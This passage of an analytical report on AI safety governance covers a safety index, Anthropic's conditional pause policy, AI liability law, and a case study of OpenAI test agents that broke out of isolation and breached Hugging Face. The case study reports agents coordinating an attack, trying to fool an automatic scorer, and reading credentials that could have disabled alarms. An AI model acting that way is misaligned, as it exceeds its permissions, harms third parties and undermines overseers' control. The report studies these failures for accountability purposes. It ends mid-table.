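| The company's own prevention | Tests for dangerous capabilities; monitoring and control of models in internal use; measures to stop customers from training safeguards away |
| Outside checks | Independent review of safety tests; external testing before release; rewards for outsiders who find flaws |
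| Law and ownership | Company structure and mandate; signature of the EU's code of practice; positions on AI safety laws |

None of the 37 indicators measures insurance, reserves or the ability to pay damages, so in that sense the index leaves out external backstops. But it counts some of what outsiders do to prevent harm as the company's own practice. For example, an external tester who finds a dangerous flaw before release makes a failure less likely. The company deserves some credit for letting the tester in, though it may not have found the flaw itself.

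Anthropic's lead over OpenAI depends partly on governance and information sharing, the two domains that deal most with structure, disclosure and policy. If the domain letters follow the same cut-offs as the overall grades, leaving out both domains would lower Anthropic's average from 2.66 to between 2.2 and 2.4, and OpenAI's from 2.28 to between 2.1 and 2.25. Anthropic's lead would shrink from 0.38 points to at most 0.32 and might almost vanish. This is only a rough test, because some of what those domains cover, such as protection for whistleblowers, does help prevent harm.

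In a clearer example from the December edition, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with governance commitments "reflected in its Public Benefit Corporation structure" and in its support for state laws such as California's SB 53. A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. That may make it easier for Anthropic to delay a profitable model, but the legal form is not a way of testing models or stopping attackers. Supporting a law is even further from a safety practice. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. If the law makes a competitor more careful, the improvement is in the competitor's practices, even if the competitor opposed the law.

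The Chinese companies' grades raise the same difficulty. In December the reviewers commended these companies for practices that Chinese regulations require, including labeling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. In July the Future of Life Institute was more guarded, writing that Alibaba Cloud's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". Counting legally required practices makes sense when judging how safe Alibaba's models are today, but the resulting grade can't show what the company would do without the law. To find that out, researchers would have to watch the same company before and after a change in the law, as economists did with the owners of fuel tanks.

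### A promise to pause that depends on competitors

Some practices can't be attributed to the company alone or its surroundings alone, even in principle. The most important is the decision to stop, which Anthropic has made partly dependent on its competitors.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say that Anthropic's earlier policy matched levels of capability to required safeguards. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. But Stelling and colleagues, who scored that version, point to a clause under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones.

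Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, making a former exception the main design. The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains two commitments to delay, both of which apply only to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause.

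| Competitors' position | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have such a model, or soon will, can contain catastrophic risk | Delay as needed until Anthropic's own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
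| At least one is close, with weak or unknown safeguards | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider" it |

Anthropic also makes a weaker promise. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, though this doesn't oblige it to pause.

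A grader who reads only this policy can't say how much harm it will prevent, because that also depends on whether the developer has a clear lead. Suppose the developer delays a new model only when it has such a lead. The model would have a 4 per cent yearly chance of causing a disaster if the developer went ahead at once, and 1 per cent after a delay. With the same staff, tests and written policy, the expected yearly risk is 1.3 per cent if the chance of a clear lead is nine in ten, and 3.4 per cent if it is one in five.

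Regulation could also change the answer. If governments made every leading developer contain catastrophic risk, Anthropic would be in the second row of the table, and its promise to match the others would take effect. No one could then say how much of the resulting caution came from the law and how much from the promise.

Anthropic says it made the change because the danger to the world depends on all developers together. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic concedes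 in the policy that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument depends on how much a pause by Anthropic would raise the risk from its competitors, which the policy doesn't estimate. Suppose Anthropic's models carry a 2 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe and a less careful competitor's carry 4 per cent. A pause removes Anthropic's 2 points, but the competitor may then attract more customers and talent, and its risk may rise. The pause makes the world safer if that rise is less than 2 points and more dangerous if it is greater. Anthropic may well be right that a pause would do harm in some situations, particularly if its models are much safer than those that would replace them, but it has a commercial interest in reaching that conclusion.

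The index's reviewers thought the change did harm beyond Anthropic. One wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's framework also leaves room to adjust requirements in response to competitors, and Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their own commitments to pause. When each company's caution depends on the others, one careless company can release the rest from their commitments. The panel therefore wants the promise to pause to be unilateral again. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when it would be dangerous. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake.

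The critics' strongest point is about verification. Anthropic itself decides whether it has a "significant lead" and whether the evidence about competitors is strong. The policy does limit this discretion. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must both approve the risk report, and the report must discuss how competitors' capabilities and safeguards compare. But a conditional promise to be as careful as everyone else restrains competitors only if they can tell when its conditions hold, which requires them to observe how careful other developers are.

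### Safety or paperwork

The index includes no check of its grades against later accidents. Credit agencies can check their ratings against defaults, but serious AI accidents are still too rare for a convincing test. OpenAI ranked first in the risk-assessment domain in the same month that its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but one incident can't confirm or refute a ranking.

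Agreement between graders is weaker evidence. Five companies appear in both the index and the study of frameworks, and the two rankings agree on the order of nine of the ten possible pairs. The exception is Meta, which comes just ahead of Google DeepMind in the study and well behind it in the index. But the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, and both groups rely heavily on what companies publish, so a misleading document would mislead both. Their agreement suggests that different people can read the same documents in much the same way, but it doesn't show whether the documents describe what happens inside the companies.

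There are signs that companies' documents sometimes don't match their practices. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results but, as Stelling and colleagues point out, released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its tests. The index's reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Conversely, a company with strong practices but sparse documents would score too low.

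Documents can still carry some information even if nobody checks them. Suppose half of all developers have good practices, and 80 per cent of those publish a detailed framework, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. A developer that publishes then has a 67 per cent chance of having good practices, and one that doesn't has a 25 per cent chance. If a law makes every developer publish, readers can no longer learn anything from the mere existence of a framework, and the chance returns to 50 per cent for all of them. Such laws may well improve the content of frameworks and give regulators something to enforce, but they also make it more important to check that content.

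### Inspection from inside

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, describes outside assessors who rerun a company's tests, examine whether the tests measure the right thing, or follow the reasoning from the results to the release decision. Others attack the model with their own methods. The forum acknowledges that documents show how a company intends its safeguards to work, not how they operate under stress, and that a document review covers only one point in time.

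An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with continuing access to its staff, systems and unreleased models, could fill some of that gap. She could see how a model behaves during the weeks of internal use that OpenAI's external testing missed. She could also examine how the company protects its model weights, which the index can't cover because companies rarely disclose their security spending, and compare the written policy with what the company did when someone wanted to ignore it.

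An outside evaluator's independence would be the weak point. The index's reviewers noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer money to outside testers, and a company that invites an evaluator in can usually ask her to leave. She would also need the right to publish her findings, which none of the twelve frameworks guaranteed.

Anthropic's current policy does some of this. It requires an outside review of a risk report when the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it may publish its criticisms if it leaves out confidential information. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer and can request further reviews. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. That review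 covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", in the policy's words, so Anthropic could pass it by producing a complete report on time, even if the model were dangerous.

A company can't cancel an audit that the law requires. The index's reviewers say the independent audits under Illinois's SB 315 can hold companies to account, provided that the state enforces the law and auditors do more than complete a checklist. Insurers may also assess a developer before they cover it. Any of these inspectors may make the company more careful, which is desirable, but they would then no longer be observing what the company does when left alone.

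The Future of Life Institute, which produces the index, accepts much of this criticism. It says that it can't verify companies' claims and must assume official reports are truthful, that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that benchmark results are a floor rather than a full picture of harm. It chose indicators on which public evidence shows meaningful differences between companies, and it publishes the evidence given to the panel so readers can form their own view. It concludes that safety needs external verification and can't rely on self-governance.

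Others object to the graders. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly, because their customers can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair point about business customers, but a malicious user has no reason to add any. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, says the survey is already affecting discussions inside the companies. If so, the index improves safety partly by embarrassing companies into better practices, and its grades also reflect outside pressure.

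## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face: which protections worked and who bore the cost

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The breach is one of the few serious AI accidents so far. Both companies and a small team of outside researchers later published detailed accounts, which make it possible to examine who supplied each protection and how well it worked.

### How a test reached a real company

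In early July, OpenAI set out to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It gave tens of thousands of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. It also switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do.

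The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use in a more restricted form.

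Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5–7 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service. It rebuilds the service and restarts the tests |
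| July 8 | Agents are back on the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach has affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An alarm about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to start shutting down the tests |
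| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the exercises (investigation summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the solutions to those exercises, but Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The attack didn't improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's scorer didn't make the check they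 were trying to get around.

The three accounts are not equally independent. OpenAI and Hugging Face described their own conduct. Wijk and colleagues, who represented the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, took no payment, but OpenAI chose which dates they could study, excluded its own response from the study, and could remove non-public information from their report. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the large volume of material, and they warn that it may have described the agents' behaviour too charitably.

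### Who supplied each protection

| Protection | Supplied by | Did it work? | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the test | OpenAI | No | How many agents tried to get out and failed |
| Monitoring | OpenAI | Partly. Security alarms went off, but monitors of the agents' reasoning were not running on these tests | Why staff thought on June 27 that the test could continue |
| The victim's defences | Hugging Face | Partly. Agents got in, but did not alter public models or published software | How much more damage the agents could have done if they had wanted to |
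| Detection of the breach | Hugging Face | Yes, within days | How long the first warning took to reach a person |
| Shutdown | OpenAI | Yes, but about a week after the breach | Why many of the agents' runs had already ended on July 12 |
| Disclosure | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes | What OpenAI withheld as commercially sensitive |
| Repair | Hugging Face, with outside specialists | Apparently | What it cost |
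| Payment | Neither company names a payer | Unclear | Whether anyone repaid Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The security team that investigated the July 4 outage removed exposed credentials and blocked a known weakness, but its leaders didn't realise that the agents had been cooperating. Another team had seen signs of this in May. OpenAI now concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

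Hugging Face reacted more quickly, though not immediately. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses language models to sort security alerts connected the signals and flagged the intrusion. The agents had spread through its internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

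Some of Hugging Face's internal defences also worked. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a company blog post summarising Hugging Face's findings, reports that a list of approved connections kept the agents out of a managed database and that no malicious change reached the code. OpenAI confirms that the agents proposed a change to a private repository and that nobody merged or released it.

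The damage stayed small partly because the agents had a narrow aim, which was not the result of either company's protections. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A criminal with the same access might have tampered with models that other companies download.

### Removing one protection at a time

One way to value a protection is to imagine the same event without it. Let H be the harm that occurred and H(−i) the harm that would have occurred if protection i had been missing and everything else had stayed the same. The contribution of that protection is then:

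H(−i) − H

When the intruders lost access to Hugging Face is a rough measure of the harm from the breach. The last agent action that Hugging Face could recover took place on July 13. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, OpenAI would probably have warned it on July 20, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted the company to have them cancelled.

| Protection removed | Intruders lose access | Extra days |
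|---|---|---|
| None | July 13 | 0 |
| Hugging Face's detection | July 20 | 7 |
| OpenAI's alarm of July 19 | July 13 | 0 |
| Both | No known date | Unknown |

By this measure, Hugging Face's detection saved it seven days of exposure and OpenAI's alarm saved it none. This understates the alarm's value, because the alarm would have ended the breach if Hugging Face had missed it. When either of two protections would have been enough, removing them one at a time makes each look less valuable than it is. The alarm also led OpenAI to stop the tests, which protected its own systems and perhaps other companies.

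The seven days are uncertain too. OpenAI (2026), in its first public statement, said Hugging Face had "detected and stopped" the activity. But Wijk and colleagues found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and they don't know why the runs ended. If the agents had used up their allotted computing time, the attack might have faded even without Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face's detection would then deserve less credit, though still some, because stolen credentials remain useful after an attack ends. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access there.

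The same reasoning can be used to estimate how much harm missing protections would have prevented. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains two such estimates. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, had it been running. In later experiments, agents could be more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

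Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI tested its protections on an incident it had already investigated. It says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the tests can't show how well the monitors would catch an unfamiliar incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On June 27 staff received one and traced it to the right test, but let the test continue. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false positive.

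A reduction of that size is hard to apply to the breach. If each agent had decided alone whether to attack, 700 attackers might have become fewer than seven. But these agents learned from each other, and some joined only because others encouraged them. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" on the message board. Fewer than seven attackers might never have found each other, or one of them might have discovered a way in and done the same damage.

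Stopping the tests earlier might not have prevented the breach either. On July 5 OpenAI took the compromised service offline, and two days later it restarted the tests after fixing the faults it knew about. Agents were on the internet again by July 8. A longer halt would have helped, but only if staff had used the time to find out what the agents had been doing.

### Protections that fail together

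Safety engineers often multiply the failure rates of separate protections. If isolation and monitoring each failed 10 per cent of the time, and the failures were independent, both would fail at once 1 per cent of the time. If shared causes are given a weight of one half in Moody's joint-default formula, that rate rises to 5.5 per cent.

OpenAI's protections shared weaknesses. The agents used one internal service both to reach the internet and to coordinate with each other. On July 19 they read stored credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, which could have helped them interfere with the alarms. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that prevention, detection and containment need several independent controls, and that some controls must protect the others from attack.

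Hugging Face's defences were more independent of OpenAI's because another company had built them. But the two companies needed each other's information to work out what had happened, so dividing the credit for that discovery would be pointless. OpenAI had a set of stolen credentials, and Hugging Face knew that it had already cancelled two of them after the breach. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison says his favourite detail is that OpenAI discovered its responsibility while asking the victim to cancel the credentials.

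One breach is also too few to estimate a failure rate reliably. If such breaches happen at random at a steady average rate, a period with exactly one is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with an average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 breaches in a period of that length. A longer record would narrow this range only if the rate stayed steady, and OpenAI has changed both its models and its safeguards since July.

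The number of failures depends on what counts as one, which is unclear. On May 26, agents in a separate training run used login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence of a link to the July breach. An analyst would record two failures if any unauthorised use of another company's service counted, but one if only break-ins to production systems did. Neither count would include a breach that both the developer and the victim missed.

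### What the breach cost, and whom

Hugging Face did most of the repair work on its own systems. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced credentials, tightened its controls and brought in outside forensic specialists. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity, so some of the work fell to people who had no part in OpenAI's test. Hugging Face gave no figure for any of this work in its disclosure.

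Other AI companies' safeguards made the investigation harder. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to an open model from Z.ai that it could run on its own computers. Such filters may well prevent more harm than they cause, but in this case they hindered the victim, while the attacking agents had been running without OpenAI's usual filters.

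OpenAI contributed to the investigation and admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models' security capabilities. This technical help probably has some value to Hugging Face, but neither company has put a price on it.

Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's technical report do not mention compensation, a legal claim or an insurance payment. Hugging Face may still have been compensated, because companies often settle such matters privately and it may have had its own insurance. Nobody outside the companies can work out the uncompensated loss, because neither the size of the harm, L, nor the amount repaid, R, is public. Whether OpenAI would have to pay depends on liability rules that are still in dispute, and whether an insurer would pay depends on the policy's exclusions.

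Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement on or before July 16, when it still didn't know who was behind it. In August, Schneier on Security asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The post compares the breach to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that got out of control. But Morris released his program on purpose, and the act's main hacking offences require that someone gained access intentionally. OpenAI says no human directed the agents' actions, so a prosecutor would find it hard to apply the law to this case, however careless the testing was.

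OpenAI also delayed some of its own research. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI says the work on safeguards came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no sum. It attributes the stronger safeguards partly to the capabilities of its next model, Astra, so the breach may account for only some of the delay.

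The pause should count as one of OpenAI's own safety practices, not as compensation to Hugging Face. It may make another failure less likely, and its cost gives OpenAI a reason to avoid one, much as a deductible does for an insured company. But the pause doesn't reimburse Hugging Face. If the delay cost OpenAI $100 million and Hugging Face spent $5 million on repairs, Hugging Face would still be out $5 million.

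### Victims and bystanders as unpaid backstops

Victims are usually last in line to pay for damage, but Hugging Face, the victim of the July breach, was the first to respond. It detected the intrusion, limited the damage and told the public four days before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. Hugging Face served as an outside backstop for OpenAI's failed test. It had not agreed to that role, and neither company has disclosed any payment for it.

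The breach also affected several bystanders, to a lesser extent. The agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The agents also stored files in a user's account on another service. In all, OpenAI linked four accounts on four services to the breach, and began notifying the services' owners.

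Free protection of this kind gives a developer less reason to pay for its own. Suppose better monitoring would cost a developer $10 million a year and prevent $21 million in expected losses, $6 million from delays to the developer and $15 million from repairs by outsiders. The monitoring would be worth its cost overall, but the developer would lose $4 million a year by paying for it. An insurer that covered the outsiders' losses could change this by charging the developer a higher premium for weak monitoring, which the victims themselves cannot do.

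Two other events show how much can depend on outsiders. OpenAI learned only in August that an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, had been accessed in June. It learned of the Hugging Face break-in nine days after it began, and found out that soon partly because Hugging Face had already investigated. Until OpenAI knew about the Medicare access, it could not warn the portal's operator or help limit any harm, so the operator had to rely on its own defences.

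The other event happened during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced models. An outside maintainer of a shared program rejected malicious code. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, routinely check proposed changes and decide which ones to accept. At that point, the test's safety depended on someone who was not responsible for running it, and a busier or less careful maintainer might have let the code through.

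## The dispute over exempting AI developers from liability

Liability law determines whether a developer must pay for harm to others, and therefore how much money it saves by preventing that harm. In early 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have exempted developers from paying for some of the worst disasters their models might cause. The company later rejected that part of the bill, which never passed. By September the US Treasury secretary was telling Congress that liability was the best safeguard available. Economic theory supports this view for harms that a company can afford to pay for, but much less for larger ones. The best-studied evidence on whether liability makes people more careful comes from medicine, and it is mixed.

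### The Illinois bill

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), usually called SB 3444, covered "critical harms", meaning disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. An AI model also had to have caused or materially enabled the disaster, either because someone used the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because the model, with no meaningful human involvement, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

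A developer would have owed nothing for such a disaster if it met three conditions:

1. It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
3. It published a transparency report, with a summary of its test results, when it released the model.

Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that was only careless would have been exempt. The developer would also have written its own protocol. The bill listed topics the protocol had to cover, such as testing, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, but set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could have met the requirement on outside assessors by stating that it used none.

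The bill let developers avoid the paperwork in several ways. A developer with a broadly similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to the EU's code of practice for AI, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. A developer could also skip the protocol and the report if it didn't reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. The bill also had no clear rule for models that are never released, such as the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

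Oddly, the $1 billion threshold would have meant that a careless developer could have owed the full amount if its model did $900 million of damage, but nothing if it did $1.1 billion. A developer would have lost the exemption if it deliberately let the damage grow, but not if it was slow to notice it. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have stayed under ordinary law, because nothing suggests that it cost anywhere near $1 billion.

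Cutinello, who covered a state Senate hearing for The Daily Line, describes SB 3444 as an OpenAI initiative. According to a WIRED article reposted by SoylentNews, OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said that approaches like it reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, and helped avoid "a patchwork of state-by-state rules". The bill would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, which fits the aim of avoiding differing state rules. But states can agree on common rules for testing and reporting without exempting anyone from paying for harm.

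Legal scholars objected mainly to the low standard of care. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior of Drexel University said that courts don't usually consider a company's state of mind when its activity is highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University said that giving companies near-total protection for meeting a weak requirement was "pretty indefensible". Anthropic also opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic had a rival proposal to promote, but the company would have benefited from the same exemption.

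Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which backed the rival proposal, said that 90 per cent of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies. A poll by an advocacy group is weak evidence of how people would judge the details, but different wording probably wouldn't eliminate a majority that large.

In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, the company said it had backed the bill as a step toward common national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the exemption for support. That explanation is hard to accept because almost nothing would have remained of the bill without the exemption. Losing it was the only penalty for a developer that ignored the bill's publishing requirements.

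The bill never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate extended its deadline three times and then returned it to the Assignments Committee on May 22. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the later version of a rival bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, as Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The law requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and undergo independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

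### Bessent's testimony

In September 2026, a congressman asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent what the administration was doing about AI safety. Bessent replied that the labs were asking for a liability exemption and that Congress should refuse. He said the best way to guarantee safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*).

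Bessent's account of what the labs wanted was at least partly wrong. A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies. Competitors that agree to slow down together may break competition law, and a waiver for such talks would not stop victims from suing over a disaster. OpenAI had backed a liability exemption in Illinois but disowned it four months before Bessent spoke.

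Bessent proposed that the threat of paying damages can serve much of the purpose of safety rules. Whether it can depends on which harms the law covers, who has to prove what, and whether the company can afford to pay.

### Other laws and bills

Legislators elsewhere have tried narrower exemptions, and some have moved in the opposite direction.

| Law or bill | Effect on the developer's liability | Status |
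|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | No liability for the largest disasters unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally | Never left committee |
| Federal RISE Act | No liability for errors when a professional uses the AI to serve a client | In committee as of June 2026 |
| California SB 813, 2025 version | Courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless the victim shows otherwise | Dropped |
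| California SB 813, final version | Courts may consider an audit, but it doesn't settle the case | Signed September 9, 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Liability for defective software, without proof of carelessness | Covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 |

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would leave responsibility with the doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use AI in their work. Under the wording on congress.wiki, the developer must publish descriptions of the model and its intended behaviour before deployment and keep them up to date. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis says the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI".

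This exemption is easier to defend than the one in Illinois. A doctor who might have to pay for a model's mistakes has a reason to buy a safer model, so the developer would still lose business if its product were unreliable. This incentive works only if the doctor can judge the model from the published documents. A patient could also go without compensation if the model made a mistake that even a careful doctor would not have noticed. Strangers killed in a cyberattack have no such professional between them and the developer, and they have no say in which model anyone buys.

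California's SB 813 gave developers stronger protection in its first version than in its final one. The first version offered certified companies what the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describe this as a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which a victim would have to overcome with evidence. Victims who sue for negligence must prove carelessness anyway, so the presumption's practical value would have depended on how much evidence courts demanded.

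The final text contains no such presumption. In a suit over harm from AI, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An audited company can use a good audit in its defence, but a victim can still win. The law doesn't require developers to hire auditors, and a company is not liable just because it fell short of one of the standards. California has until January 2028 to set the rules for designating the auditors.

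The EU's directive, adopted in 2024, goes further in victims' favour. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable if a defect causes death, injury or certain other losses. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes a case excessively hard to prove, the court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely. The 1985 version let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical products, but the new directive drops that option.

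Only individuals can claim under the directive, though, and it doesn't cover damage to property or data used exclusively for work, so it would not help a company like Hugging Face recover the cost of a breach. Manufacturers can usually avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence may matter a great deal for AI, because developers often can't explain why their models behave as they do. Courts will also have to decide when a misused model is defective.

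Some American legislators want similar rules. A Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin would classify AI systems as products and let individuals and attorneys general sue over harm, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). In the session that considered SB 3444, an Illinois senator introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which covers defective design and inadequate warnings.

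### When the company cannot pay

Liability encourages care only up to the amount a company can lose. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Expected harm falls by $500 million a year, so for society, the precaution is worth its cost.

Now suppose the developer is strictly liable but can pay only $10 billion. It would lose $10 billion in a disaster whether the harm was $10 billion or $100 billion. The precaution would save it 0.5 per cent of $10 billion, or $50 million a year, so the developer would not spend $200 million on it. A developer that could pay $130 billion would save the full $500 million and would take the precaution.

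With a cost of care C, a harm L, an ability to pay A, and chances of disaster p₀ without the precaution and p₁ with it, a strictly liable company that cares only about money takes the precaution if:

C < (p₀ − p₁) · min(L, A)

The company needs to be able to pay at least $40 billion before this precaution is worth the cost. Even a large company can face the same problem if the possible harm is larger still. Suppose the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm and the precaution costs $1 billion. Expected harm falls by $5 billion a year, but the company with $130 billion saves only $650 million, so it declines too. It would need to be able to pay at least $200 billion for the precaution to be worth the cost.

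Steven Shavell named this *The Judgment Proof Problem* in 1986. John Summers had examined it three years earlier in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, and both found that negligence can give a company with limited money a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does. Under strict liability, a precaution saves the company only the reduction in risk. Under negligence, a precaution that meets the legal standard saves it the entire expected bill, and the condition becomes:

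C < p₀ · min(L, A)

In the first example, a court that weighed costs against benefits would expect the developer to take the precaution, because it costs $200 million and its benefit is $500 million. The small company still declines, because the precaution would save it only 1 per cent of $10 billion, or $100 million. But the larger company now takes the $1 billion precaution against the $1 trillion disaster, because doing so saves it $1.3 billion.

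| Harm and cost of care | Company can pay | Saving, strict liability | Victims' uncompensated loss | Saving, negligence | Victims' uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
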